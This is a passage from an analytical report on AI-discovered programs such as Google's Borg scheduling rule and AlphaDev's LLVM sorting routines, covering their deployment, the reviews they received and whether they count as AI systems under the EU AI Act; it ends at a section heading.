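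In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues quoted Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, as saying that AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the silicon of the next generation of TPUs. They did not identify the circuit. It could be the one they described in 2025, because chips take years to design and both descriptions refer to upcoming TPUs. But Dean may well have meant a later circuit, because they called the 2025 edit a "simple code rewrite", which does not sound counterintuitive, and by 2026 Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve in TPU design.

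Public sources do not establish whether the two circuits are the same. If they are, Dean's description omits that ordinary design tools also found the improvement. If they are not, the second could be a more important result, but Google has published no measurements of it.

### Spanner, caches and compilers

In their 2026 review, Novikov and colleagues also list three newer software results, each in a sentence or two, but they do not say that Google deployed any of the three programs.

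Spanner, Google's distributed database, stores data in a log-structured merge tree, which writes new data in batches and later merges them in the background. This merging, called compaction, rewrites some of the data. AlphaEvolve refined the heuristics that control compaction and reduced write amplification, the ratio of data written to storage to data in the original request, by 20%. For example, if a gigabyte of new data used to cause 10 gigabytes of writing, it would now cause 8.

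Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve "improved the efficiency of Google Spanner", which suggests a change to the live database, but the 20% reduction in writing could also come from replaying recorded requests in a test system. Merging less often reduces writing but can slow reads or take up more space, and the review has no figures for either.

The second result is a set of cache replacement policies. A cache keeps in fast memory the data that a system is likely to need again, and its replacement policy chooses what to remove when the cache fills up. AlphaEvolve helped discover more efficient policies in two days, whereas earlier work by people had taken months. The review does not specify the kind of cache or the size of the gain. It also does not specify whether Google adopted the policies, so they count only as found.

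The wording is weakest for the third result, where Novikov and colleagues credit AlphaEvolve with "insights" for compiler strategies that reduced the storage footprint of software by nearly 9%. Engineers may have studied AlphaEvolve's output and then written the strategies themselves. If so, the final code would not strictly be a discovered program, even though the idea came from the search.

*Magellan* (2026) describes a project that could be the source of the 9%, although Novikov and colleagues do not name it. The project used AlphaEvolve to write rules for function inlining in LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. Inlining replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. Copying a long function into many places makes a program larger, but copying a very short one can make it smaller, because the call itself takes up space. The goal was to find the rules that produced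 the smallest programs.

A neural network can already make this decision in LLVM. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve's rules received the same measurements of the code as the network would. In another, they received only the function call and had to get any other information from LLVM. A discovered rule can therefore replace the neural network in the compiler. Only the network has learned weights, but users might not notice which one they have.

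The review also calls AlphaEvolve itself a core component of Google's infrastructure. This claim is about the search system and does not establish that any particular program is deployed. Google could run searches every day and deploy only a few of the results.

### Uses outside Google

Google Cloud made AlphaEvolve generally available on July 9, 2026. In the announcement, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote or describe 16 organisations that had used it, including chip makers and a games studio. Most of the accounts report a gain but do not indicate whether the new program replaced the old one.

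FM Logistic provides the strongest evidence that a discovered program with no learned component is running in production. It used AlphaEvolve to improve the routes that staff take through a warehouse, a version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest trip through a set of points. The new routes were 10.4% more efficient than those from an already optimised method, and the company says they save more than 15,000 kilometres a year. The annual figure suggests that the routes are in use, but the company could have projected it from a trial.

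Several other customers optimised ordinary software. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, reports that its editor's performance improved by at least 15%. The company's director of engineering describes AlphaEvolve's programs as candidates for testing and says that engineers still decide what to release. Kuro Games reports substantial gains on some of its servers but gives no figure. Neither company says it has deployed the new code.

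For some customers, the work was at an earlier stage. Kinaxis, a supply-chain software company, reports that in "early testing" on benchmark data, forecasts were more than 22% more accurate and running times were more than 90% shorter. Infineon describes initial experiments in chip design. Oak Ridge National Laboratory deployed AlphaEvolve itself, rather than a program it had discovered, on the Frontier supercomputer to generate and test kernels for graphics processors. One of the laboratory's scientists called the work a first step.

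Researchers outside Google have also applied the approach to a problem much like Borg's. In *Learning Virtual Machine Scheduling in Cloud Computing through Language Agents*, Wu, Wang and colleagues had a language model write rules for placing virtual machines on servers. Their method, MiCo, first finds several rules for different mixes of requests, then finds code that chooses among them based on the last 200 requests. They tested it on recorded requests from Huawei's cloud and Microsoft's Azure, and did not report any live use.

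On about nine days of Azure requests, MiCo achieved 71.5% of the result of a solver that knew every request in advance. A single rule from FunSearch achieved 70.6%, and best fit 65.5%. However, Wu and colleagues developed the rules on these same requests. On the Azure test data, MiCo and the standard methods had similar median results, although MiCo did better on some request sequences.

The Huawei results were more encouraging, since rules developed for 50 servers also beat the standard heuristics on 100. But rules developed on Huawei's requests scored only 63.5% on Azure's, below best fit. The packing rules had the same weakness in Sim and colleagues' tests. This could matter less to a company like Google, which can develop a rule for its own workloads and test it on recent data, but those workloads will also change over time.

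Wu and colleagues' rules are also much longer than Borg's. The rule they print has dozens of lines, with several weights, penalties and bonuses. The length was partly their choice, since they had told the model to make each version "more complex and efficient", with several conditions and loops. Whether a discovered program is as short and readable as the Borg formula depends on what people ask the search to produce.

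### Programs with a learned part

Many of AlphaEvolve's commercial successes are improvements to machine-learning models. Its changes to DeepConsensus, a Google model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. Novikov and colleagues write that this is already helping scientists at PacBio, which makes sequencing instruments. Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve to improve the training of one of its largest transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. The search explored nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks, doubled the training speed and improved the model's quality. AlphaEvolve also improved a neural network for electricity-grid problems, raising the share for which it found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%.

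DeepConsensus and Klarna's transformer would be machine-learning models even if people had written all the surrounding code, so the question of whether a fixed rule legally counts as AI does not arise for them.

Some programs are hard to place in either category. Pebble, another customer, wanted better predictions of how fast graphics processors would run AI models. An existing Nvidia tool multiplied every estimate by the same correction factor, 0.8. AlphaEvolve replaced that factor with formulas that adapt to the workload, which reduced the error by 56%. Pebble calls the result a "learned efficiency function", but a formula with constants fitted to data can be as short and fixed as the Borg rule. Pebble had not yet integrated the formulas at the time of the announcement.

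The table shows the main programs, with the furthest stage that public sources support:

| Program | Stage | Learned part |
|---|---|---|
| Borg scheduling rule | Measured live | No |
| Tiling rule for Gemini's training | Running live | None reported |
| TPU circuit edit (2025) | Merged | No |
| "Counterintuitive" TPU circuit (2026) | Merged | None reported |
| Spanner compaction heuristics | Benchmarked, perhaps live | None reported |
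| FM Logistic's routing method | Benchmarked, perhaps live | None reported |
| Compiler strategies | Benchmarked, perhaps live | Not stated |
| FlashAttention code | Benchmarked | No, but it runs inside a neural network |
| FunSearch's packing rules | Benchmarked | No |
| MiCo's virtual-machine rules | Benchmarked | No |
| Cache replacement policies | Found | Not stated |
| DeepConsensus | Running live | Yes |
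| Klarna's transformer | Benchmarked, perhaps live | Yes |

Only the Borg rule and the tiling rule are both expressly described as deployed and, as far as anyone outside Google can tell, free of machine learning. Google has published the code for the Borg rule. A regulator would have to ask the company for the code of the tiling rule and of any other programs that may be in use.

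## What review the programs received before deployment

Before deploying a discovered program, a company can review both the finished code and the process that produced it, including the evaluator, the data and the record of what the search tried. A fault in one may not be visible in the other. The possible division by zero in the Borg formula is visible in the code alone. But if Google's simulator had misjudged how long jobs tend to run, the search would have favoured rules suited to those incorrect run times, and the resulting formula might still have looked sensible.

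Held-out data is a fair test only if nobody used it to choose the program. If engineers try 50 candidates on the same held-out workloads and keep the best, its score will tend to be too high, even though the search never saw those workloads. A reviewer would therefore need the record of the search to include how many candidates were tested on them.

### Kinds of check

Six kinds of check are relevant here:

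- Simulation: running the program in a model of the live system. This is quick and harmless, but it repeats any mistakes in the model.
- Held-out data: scoring the program on cases that the search did not use.
- Comparison with reference code: giving the old and new code the same inputs, often random ones, and checking that the outputs match. Random inputs can miss rare cases.
- Human inspection or proof: reading the code, or showing by argument that it is right for every input.
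- Staged rollout: releasing the program to a small part of the system first, then widening the release if nothing goes wrong. Engineers can roll back to the old code if something does.
- Measurement after release: comparing the live system's behaviour with what the tests predicted.

Some of these checks test correctness (whether the program ever breaks a stated requirement), and others test performance (how well it does its job). A sorting routine that returns numbers in the wrong order is incorrect, and comparing its output with that of older code can reveal the error. A scheduling rule has no single right answer, so simulation and held-out data can only measure whether its choices are better on average. Staged rollout and later measurement can catch both kinds of problem if someone monitors the relevant metrics.

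### The checks Google describes

AlphaEvolve scored candidates for the Borg rule on historical snapshots of workloads and machine capacity. Novikov and colleagues write that the new rule then beat the existing one on a separate set of recent workloads, which led to the fleet-wide release.

Testing the rule on recent workloads was a good choice. If they were newer than the snapshots, as the wording suggests, the test resembled deployment, where a rule found on old data has to handle new jobs. However, Google seems to have used the same simulator to find the rule and to test it, so only the live measurements could have exposed an error in the simulator. These agreed with the simulator's results, which is good evidence that it was accurate about stranded resources, but weaker evidence about anything else the rule might affect.

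Novikov and colleagues also mention that an "early version" of AlphaEvolve found the Borg formula, so the system they describe may differ from the one that produced the formula now in use. For example, AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade candidates for qualities such as simplicity, and discard those that fail. Nobody outside Google knows whether the formula is short because of a step like this or by luck.

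Testing the tiling rule on the held-out half of the matrix shapes shows whether it works for other shapes engineers were already using, but a future model could need shapes unlike any in either half. Novikov and colleagues argue that the kernel stays correct by construction, because the rule decides only how to divide up the multiplication. That argument holds only if the kernel works properly at every tile size the rule can return, which depends on the surrounding code.

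AlphaEvolve's edits to the FlashAttention code needed a stricter check because they changed the code that does the calculation. During the search, the evaluator compared every proposed edit with the original code on random inputs. Human experts then "rigorously confirmed" that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Novikov and colleagues do not explain how. The experts might have written a formal proof or reasoned through the edits one at a time. The work may have been slow, because the compiler produces this form of code for debugging, not for people to edit. Google makes its strongest correctness claim about this program, the only one of the four that it has not said it deployed.

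For the TPU circuit, the proposed design had to pass "robust verification methods" showing that it still did the same job, and TPU designers also validated the change. A mistake could be expensive, since engineers cannot change a circuit once the chip is made. Novikov and colleagues thank four people for verifying and validating the results, and a fifth for the infrastructure that evaluated the circuits. Synthesis tools also found the same improvement, which gives some extra reassurance because they are designed to simplify a circuit without changing what it computes.

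The acknowledgements also thank people for "reviewing this work": four for the Borg rule, five each for the tiling rule and the TPU circuit, and three for FlashAttention. None of the four for the Borg rule is credited with leading or contributing to that project, so there was probably some independent scrutiny inside Google. But "this work" could mean the code, the case for deploying it or a draft of the paper.

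### What Google has not disclosed

Google has published almost nothing about what happened between the successful tests and the full release. For the Borg rule, the missing information includes:

- who approved the change;
- which cells received it first, and how long each stage lasted;
- what results would have made engineers roll it back;
- how it affected particular kinds of job, such as low-priority or very large ones;
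- whether anyone audited the simulator;
- whether anyone outside Google reviewed the rule or the evidence for it.

The most important gap may be how the new rule affects different kinds of job. Google could recover 0.7% of its computing resources while some jobs waited longer or were evicted more often, and the average would not show it. Google has had a way to check for this since at least 2015, when Verma and colleagues wrote that Borg's engineers used their simulator to see whether a planned change to a cell would evict important jobs. Google may well have run the same check on the new rule.

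Google's public engineering guidance calls for a second engineer to review a code change before it enters the shared codebase. Its reliability engineers also recommend "canarying", which means trying a release on a small part of a service before the rest. Borg's division into cells makes this convenient, because engineers can switch a few cells and compare them with the others. A change to how Borg ranks machines for jobs across the whole fleet probably went through both steps, but this is an inference from Google's general practice. Even if the inference is right, an ordinary code review would have covered the seven-line function, and perhaps not the simulator or the search.

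An outside reviewer has to take most of the process on trust, because little about it has been published. Companies rarely publish the approval history of human-written scheduler changes either, so the lack of detail is not evidence of a careless release.

Even less is public about the newer programs. Google DeepMind (2026) gives figures for Spanner's compaction heuristics and for the compiler strategies but doesn't describe how either was tested. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius describe a process in which customers of the commercial service optimise a program and then deploy it, with no separate review step. Customers can include correctness and operational limits in the scoring function, but then they have to anticipate everything a reviewer might have noticed.

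The customers quoted in the same announcement seem to differ in how much they rely on the search. Coolblue credits part of its better forecast to changes "proposed and validated by AlphaEvolve", while JetBrains leaves the benchmark and the review to its engineers. These are short promotional quotes, so Coolblue may have done more checking than it describes.

### How AlphaDev found its sorting routines

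The one deployed program with a public review record came from an older DeepMind system, AlphaDev. AlphaDev used reinforcement learning, without a language model, to train a neural network to write assembly code, the low-level instructions that a processor runs. The resulting code went into libc++, the C++ standard library of the LLVM compiler project, where any program that uses the library's ordinary sort function can call it.

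Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, turned programming into a single-player game in which AlphaDev added one instruction to a program each turn. The game then ran the unfinished program on test sequences and gave a reward based on its correctness and its speed or length. The main targets were routines that sort exactly three, four or five items, because a large sort breaks its list into small pieces and calls such routines many times.

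Routines this small are unusually easy to check. If a program only compares values and moves them around, its behaviour depends only on their relative order. Three different numbers have 6 possible orderings, and five have 120. Allowing for ties raises the totals to 13 and 541, which a computer can still test almost instantly. No comparable test exists for a scheduling rule, since nobody can list every workload a data centre might receive.

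AlphaDev's routine for sorting three items used 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version, and people could work out why it was safe. At one point, the standard method finds the smallest of three values, A, B and C. An earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so the program only needs to find the smaller of A and B, which saves an instruction. Mankowitz and colleagues also used a brute-force search of roughly 10³² possible programs to prove that no routine for three items could be shorter.

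The AlphaDev researchers then translated the assembly code into C++, because LLVM's developers maintain the library in that language. To sort five items, they chose a routine with 43 instructions over their shortest, which had 42, because the longer one made for more efficient C++. LLVM therefore received a human translation of the program AlphaDev had discovered. The C++ needed its own tests, because the tests AlphaDev passed during its search applied to the assembly code.

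Mankowitz and colleagues report that the new routines made sorting up to 70% faster for sequences of five items and about 1.7% faster for those with more than 250,000. They measured this on Intel, AMD and ARM processors.

### The public review at LLVM

Gelmi (2022) submitted the code to LLVM on behalf of DeepMind on 24 January 2022, in a patch titled *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*. LLVM's reviewers knew from the start that a machine had found the code, because Gelmi stated in the second sentence of the submission that reinforcement learning had generated the functions. The paper on AlphaDev did not appear until June 2023, so the reviewers had to judge the code mostly from the patch, the benchmarks and Gelmi's answers.

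The first response came 22 minutes later from a reviewer known as philnik, who asked for several changes and called `__magic_swap` "a really bad name" for a function. Many of the later comments were also about names, style or support for older versions of C++. Others led to better tests or changed when the library would use the new code.

Reviewers noticed early that some benchmark results for sorting four items looked poor. O'Dwyer (2022), another reviewer, was willing to accept this in return for faster large sorts, but added that he had only "glanced briefly" at the code. Gelmi attributed the poor results to an unrealistic benchmark. A processor predicts which way a program will branch and loses time when the prediction is wrong. The tests sorted the same ordering repeatedly, so the predictions for the old code were nearly always right. AlphaDev's routines avoid branches by using instructions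 that select one of two values, and they did well on random data.

O'Dwyer later found that the code made needless copies of the comparator, the function that decides which of two items should come first. He also asked why an existing test had not caught this. The test used only pointers, which the new routines did not handle, so it never reached the faulty code. Gelmi added tests with integers.

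A more serious concern was slow comparators, because AlphaDev's routines call the comparator more often on average than the old ones. The extra calls hardly matter when comparing two numbers, but Gelmi expected the new code to be slower in cases such as sorting a list of item numbers by looking up a large record for each one. Louis Dionne, who had the final say, suggested using the new code only with simple comparators such as "less than", and Gelmi made that change. Gelmi had already tried extending the code to a more complicated type of data at philnik's suggestion, but left that extension out after finding that it made small sorts up to 14% slower on an ARM processor.

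Dionne also realised that the library's sorting tests were thin. They checked only that the output was in order, so a routine that overwrote a whole list with copies of one number would have passed. Gelmi added more kinds of data and a check that the output contained the same items as the input. The weak tests predated AlphaDev's code and could have missed a bug in anyone's sorting code.

Dionne approved the patch on 6 April, calling it a "no-brainer" now that it applied to fewer cases. The LLVM project merged it two days later, about eleven weeks after Gelmi submitted it.

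None of the reviewers asked about the search, including how AlphaDev had been rewarded, which inputs it was tested on or how many other programs it had found. That was probably reasonable for this code, because the routines were short, philnik had checked the sorting logic, and anyone could rerun the tests and benchmarks. A similar review would give much less assurance about the Borg rule, because the case for that rule depends on a simulator that reviewers would not see by reading the code.

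### Later criticism and changes

In *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, Neri (2023) soon challenged the claim that AlphaDev had beaten the best human code. He timed a simple C++ routine for sorting three items against AlphaDev's. Excluding the test's fixed overhead, AlphaDev's routine took about 6% longer, even though it had 17 instructions and the simple one compiled to 18. Neri thought somebody had very likely written the simple routine before. He published the code so that others could repeat the test on their own machines, where the result might differ.

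Even if Neri is right, the new code was faster than libc++'s previous code, which is what the reviewers had checked. They had not asked whether a simple hand-written alternative would do as well. During the review, Dionne thought the improvement came basically from avoiding branches, a technique programmers already knew. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both this and the instruction AlphaDev skipped.

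No serious defect in the routines has been publicly reported. LLVM's change log for the sorting file contains no reports of wrong results from them between February 2023 and January 2025. The log would not show a problem that nobody reported, but sorting is so common that an ordinary error would have been hard to miss.

A different change to the same file, apparently written by hand, did cause trouble. Two months after Gelmi's submission, *Modify std::sort* (nilayvaish, 2022) proposed a new way of dividing up large lists that made some sorts up to 50% faster. *Revert the bitset sort optimization* (Dionne, 2023) led to the new method's removal from version 16 of LLVM in April 2023. Some users' comparators broke the rules that sorting depends on, for instance by treating each of two items as smaller than the other. With the new method, such a comparator could make the sort read memory outside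 the list, which is potentially dangerous.

AlphaDev's routines stayed in that release. They could not have caused this problem, because they access only the three, four or five positions they are given. This one case does not show that machine-found code is safer. But the risk came from an assumption about the code's users, and knowing whether a person or a machine wrote the code would not have helped reviewers find it.

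Developers have since edited AlphaDev's routines like any other part of the library. *Reapply "Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit"* (Klauser, 2024) renamed them and made the three-item routine report whether it had moved anything. LLVM had withdrawn an earlier version of this change because it slowed down small sorts, then restored it because it also fixed a slowdown in larger sorts.

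AlphaDev also produced a hashing function, which turns a piece of data into a short code that helps a program find it again. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) reports that the function was 30% faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes and that Google released it in Abseil, another open-source library, but does not describe how anyone reviewed it. Hashing is harder to check than sorting because a good hashing function also has to avoid giving too many different inputs the same code, and nobody can test every possible set of inputs.

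### LLVM's current policy

LLVM had no formal policy on AI-assisted code when Gelmi submitted the routines. It adopted one in January 2026, when Kleckner (2026) closed the proposal *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. LLVM said in an accompanying note that it made the change because "nuisance contributions" made with language models had increased during 2025.

Under LLVM's policy, contributors may use any tool, but they must read and review everything a language model has written before asking others to look at it. The contributor is considered the author, is fully accountable for the work, and is expected to be able to answer questions about it. Contributors must label submissions that contain substantial tool-generated material, and they may not let an AI agent post code or comments without human approval. If a maintainer thinks a submission falls short, the contributor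 must further justify why it is worth reviewing.

Gelmi's submission would probably have met these requirements, because a person presented it, disclosed where it came from and answered detailed questions for weeks. The requirements would be harder to meet for some other discovered programs. Herrmann and Pallez could not work out from the code alone what FunSearch's Weibull rule was doing, and a contributor who understood it no better would struggle to explain it to a reviewer.

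The policy is mainly meant to protect maintainers' time. It does not require contributors to submit an evaluator, test data or a record of the search. LLVM also states that the labels exist to help reviewers, not to track which parts of the project came from a machine, so readers cannot rely on them to find every discovered program in LLVM.

Under the policy, some evidence does count for more than a contributor's word. One of the policy's examples of a good submission includes a proof from Alive2, a tool that can check whether optimised code still behaves like the original. LLVM calls this "a strong signal of value and correctness". Such a proof would suit a change like the FlashAttention edits, but it would be less useful for an inlining rule like the ones in the Magellan project. Inlining should leave a program's results unchanged, so reviewers need benchmarks and held-out code to test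 whether the rule makes the program smaller.

### Correctness and performance checks compared

Every test that Google describes for the Borg and tiling rules measured performance. The correctness of these rules depends on the surrounding code, which limits what a bad choice can do. Google checked correctness directly for the circuit and the attention code, where an error could have changed the result of a calculation. This is a sensible way to divide the effort, but Google leaves some questions unanswered, such as whether anybody tested the Borg rule on a job that requests no CPU.

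| Program | Correctness checks | Performance checks | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borg scheduling rule | Borg rules out unsuitable machines first; no separate test described | Simulator, then recent held-out workloads | Google measured the whole fleet |
| Tiling rule for Gemini's training | The rule leaves the multiplication itself unchanged; no separate test described | Timing on TPUs, with half the shapes held out | 1% less training time, but unclear whether measured live |
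| TPU circuit edit (2025) | Circuit verification, then validation by TPU designers | Search aimed to reduce area and power; no results published | Nothing published |
| FlashAttention code | Random inputs compared with the original code, then expert confirmation for all inputs | Timing of the code | Not known to be deployed |
| AlphaDev's sorting routines | Test sequences during the search, then public code review and wider library tests | Benchmarks on three types of processor | Public change log and outside criticism |
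| AlphaDev's hashing function | None described | Speed comparison | Nothing published beyond an estimate of use |
| Spanner heuristics and compiler strategies | None described | One figure each, with no method | Not known to be deployed |

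## Whether the scheduling rule is an AI system under EU law

Apart from its rules on general-purpose AI models, the European Union's AI Act regulates only "AI systems". Article 3(1) defines the term in seven parts, and the hardest to apply is that an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The Borg rule only adds and divides four numbers each time it runs, which seems odd to call inference. Its development might still count, because the European Commission reads the word to include some of what happens while people are building a system, and AlphaEvolve built this rule by testing candidates on workload data.

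The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Legislators added other definitions to Article 3 but left its definition of an AI system unchanged, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the text shows (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Recital 12, part of the Act's preamble, helps to interpret the definition by explaining what legislators meant by inference. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give more detail, with examples. The recital carries more weight because legislators adopted it as part of the Act, whereas the Commission describes its guidelines as non-binding.

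### The function, the scheduler and Borg

The definition applies to a "system", so the first step is to decide where the system begins and ends. The published function is probably too small to count by itself, because it only gives one machine a score and leaves the choice to other code. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) examines a similar component in credit scoring. Lenders often sort a figure such as monthly income into bands before a scoring model uses it. Software that chooses the bands is not an AI system by itself, because it makes no prediction, recommendation or decision. Yet it can make the whole scoring system count as one, in which case looking only at the final model would give the wrong answer. Likewise, the Borg function matters as part of the scheduler that uses it.

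Taking all of Borg as the system has the opposite problem. Since early 2024, Google has also used NILAS, a scheduling method that predicts how long virtual machines will run. According to Google Research, engineers compiled its learned model directly into the Borg scheduler. Borg might therefore be an AI system because of NILAS, even if AlphaEvolve's formula does not make it one. The difference the formula makes is easier to see in a simpler, hypothetical scheduler that filters machines, ranks them with the discovered rule and contains no learned model.

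The rule may settle only a small part of each decision. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) reports that when Borg places virtual machines, it compares the candidate machines on one criterion at a time and uses the next only to break ties. Packing quality is one of the last criteria. If the discovered rule applies at that point, its scores cannot override the earlier criteria. But the AI Act does not require a system to settle any minimum share of a decision, and the 0.7% gain suggests that the rule changes where jobs go.

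### The elements other than inference

The simplified scheduler meets most of the definition without difficulty:

| Element of Article 3(1) | Does the scheduler meet it? |
|---|---|
| "Machine-based" | Yes, it is software running on computers |
| "Varying levels of autonomy" | Yes, it places jobs without a person approving each one |
| "May exhibit adaptiveness" | No, but the word "may" makes this optional |
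| "Explicit or implicit objectives" | Yes, its goal is to leave fewer resources stranded |
| Inference | Disputed |
| Outputs such as decisions | Yes, it chooses a machine |
| Influence on an environment | Yes, the choice determines where a program runs |

The autonomy requirement does little to distinguish the Borg rule from AI, because the Commission sets a low bar for it. A system is autonomous enough if it turns inputs into an output that nobody manually controls or exactly specifies. Linklaters' *EU*, a law firm's commentary on the Commission's guidelines, points out that most computer programs, such as Microsoft Word, run automatically once written.

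Poretschkin notes that one could read "exactly specified by a human" more strictly, so that a program following only human-written rules would have no autonomy. Autonomy would then depend on who wrote the rules, which is also the main issue in deciding whether the program meets the inference requirement. The law professor Philipp Hacker, whom Poretschkin cites, considers inference the only part of the definition that distinguishes AI from conventional software.

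### The argument for inclusion

The argument that the scheduler is an AI system has three premises:

1. A system can meet the inference element because of how people built it, even if it learns nothing once it is running.
2. AlphaEvolve used AI techniques to derive the scheduling rule from data.
3. None of the exclusions in recital 12 or the guidelines covers the result.

If all three hold, the scheduler falls within Article 3(1), despite being as fixed and predictable as any hand-written program.

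### Inference in the building phase

The Commission divides a system's life into a building phase and a use phase, and says that an element of the definition may be present in only one of them (guidelines, paragraph 10). It ties the phrase about inferring how to generate outputs to the building phase (paragraph 29). Recital 12 supports this by describing inference partly as a capability "to derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". *How to Define an AI System under the AI Act* (Bellon, Capel and colleagues, 2025), a short guide from a confederation of data protection organisations, also takes inference to cover both phases.

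Somebody who read Article 3(1) without the recital might look only at the running program, because the article refers to what the system infers from "the input it receives". Borg's scheduler receives jobs and a list of machines, but never the historical snapshots that AlphaEvolve used.

However, a reading limited to the running program is hard to apply to ordinary machine learning. The Commission uses a trained spam filter as an example of an AI system, but a filter that a company trains once and then freezes applies the same arithmetic to every message. *How many neurons must a system compute before you can call it* (2025), a commentary on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, observes that a single artificial neuron only multiplies, adds and normalises, and that linear regression does much the same. The basic operations inside AI and traditional software are identical.

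The amount of arithmetic could distinguish the frozen filter from a hand-written formula, but neither the Act nor the Commission gives a threshold. The most obvious difference is that training produced the filter. The premise that the building phase matters to the classification therefore looks secure.

### Derivation from data

AlphaEvolve used workload data to produce an algorithm, which fits Recital 12's phrase about deriving algorithms from data almost literally. The recital mentions two groups of techniques: machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches". The Commission includes "search and optimisation methods" in the second group, along with inductive programming, which constructs programs from examples. AlphaEvolve combines a machine-learning model with an evolutionary search, so its method arguably belongs to both groups.

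Trained models, like the scheduling rule, come from a process separate from the system that uses them. To build NILAS, as Ling and colleagues describe it, Google's software collects past records of virtual machines and a training library fits a model to them. Borg receives only the finished model. If the scheduling rule fell outside the definition because AlphaEvolve did the inferring and the scheduler merely uses the result, hardly any trained model would be an AI system.

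A more promising objection is that a trained model still contains something learned, namely its weights or thresholds, while the Borg formula has no constants fitted to data. Poretschkin offers a way to assess this, with a scale for how much the data shaped a program:

- Level 0: people fixed the whole rule in advance.
- Level 1: people chose the form of the rule, and data set its numbers, as in ordinary regression.
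- Level 2: data selected one of several forms that people had specified.
- Level 3: data determined the form itself, as when software builds a decision tree.
- Level 4: data also shaped the features the system uses, as in deep neural networks.

Poretschkin considers Level 0 outside the EU definition, Levels 3 and 4 inside it, and Levels 1 and 2 unclear. The scale covers learning from data, and Poretschkin does not apply it to program search. If one does, the Borg rule probably belongs at Level 3, because AlphaEvolve could rewrite the function freely and the workload data helped determine which terms survived. The lack of fitted constants would then matter little, because the choice of terms is more basic than the value of a constant.

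"Probably" is necessary because Google has not published a record of the search. Gemini might have proposed the formula early on from its general knowledge of packing problems, and the evaluator might have scored it above a handful of alternatives. In that case, the data was used for little more than selecting among formulas, which is closer to Level 2. A regulator would need the search record to determine whether this happened.

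### Code that a language model writes on request

The argument for inclusion could easily cover too much software. If an office worker asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet macro that highlights overdue invoices, the macro falls outside recital 12's exclusion for rules "defined solely by natural persons", because a language model wrote it. Yet few people would call the macro an AI system.

The recital excludes purely human rules from the definition, but it doesn't include every other rule. The macro must still meet the inference element, and there is little reason to think it does. The chatbot wrote it from an instruction, and nobody scored versions of it against invoice data. The Borg rule is different because AlphaEvolve selected it for its results on Google's workloads. This argument depends more on the evaluator and the data than on the language model, so it would apply equally to a rule found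 by traditional genetic programming.

AlphaDev's sorting routines are a harder case. Reinforcement learning produced them, and the Commission lists reinforcement learning among the techniques that enable inference. Under the broad interpretation of the building phase, every program that calls the C++ library's sort function could therefore be an AI system. One could argue that a sorted list is not a prediction, content, a recommendation or a decision, although Article 3(1) gives these only as examples of outputs, or that AlphaDev learned from checks on correctness and speed rather than from data about the world. Neither argument is decisive. A court could reasonably cite the sorting routines as a reason to reject the broad interpretation.

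### The exclusion for optimisation

The guidelines also exclude some kinds of software from the definition, including basic data processing such as filtering a customer database (paragraph 46). This exclusion applies only if there was no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage of the system's life. That condition is hard for the Borg rule to meet because AlphaEvolve found the rule through a search.

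Paragraphs 41 to 45 are a more serious obstacle. They exclude some systems that improve mathematical optimisation, even if those systems use machine learning. The Commission says such systems can supply "learned approximations, heuristics, or search strategies". Scheduling is an optimisation problem and the Borg rule is a heuristic. The Commission's reason for the exclusion also applies to the rule. It says these systems have a "limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their output", and a fixed formula cannot adjust its output at all.

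One of the Commission's examples closely resembles Borg. A satellite operator uses machine learning to predict network traffic and to divide power and bandwidth among transponders, the devices that relay signals. The Commission places this system outside the definition of an AI system. If a live learned model can allocate bandwidth without being an AI system, a fixed formula that helps allocate processors and memory probably isn't one either.

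The Commission's satellite example may not cover Google's scheduling rule. The example assumes "similar performance to established methods", whereas Google adopted the new rule because it did better than the old one. But the improvement was 0.7% of the fleet's resources, which a lawyer could reasonably call similar performance, however much it is worth to Google. The Commission gives no figure for how large a difference must be before performance is no longer similar.

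The other answer relies on paragraph 45, which contrasts improvements in computational performance with changes to how a system makes decisions. In the Commission's weather example, machine learning approximates cloud behaviour to speed up a forecast, but established physics models still produce the forecast. The Borg rule changes which machines the scheduler chooses, rather than helping it reach the same choice faster. This distinguishes it from the weather model, but less clearly from the satellite system, which also decides how to share out resources.

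Critics have attacked this exclusion more than any other part of the guidelines. The most damaging criticism concerns recital 12, which states that the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing. In paragraph 42, the Commission writes that some models can infer without going beyond it. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), a statement from an Irish civil liberties group, and Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act* both call this a contradiction. Poretschkin finds the paragraph confusing for the same reason and adds that fitting almost any machine-learning model is itself an optimisation problem. Linklaters makes a similar point and objects that the exclusion seems to depend on a system's purpose instead of its technology.

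The Commission also suggests that many years of established use could indicate that a system does only basic data processing. By that criterion, the Borg rule would look more like AI than best fit simply because it is newer. ICCL argues that a method's age should be irrelevant.

Most of these criticisms date from February 2025, when the Commission first published the guidelines. The Commission kept the disputed passages when it formally adopted the guidelines that July. A company may still rely on those passages in good faith, and a national authority may follow them, but a court that found they conflicted with recital 12 would have good reason to prefer the recital.

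### Classical heuristics and the engineers' part

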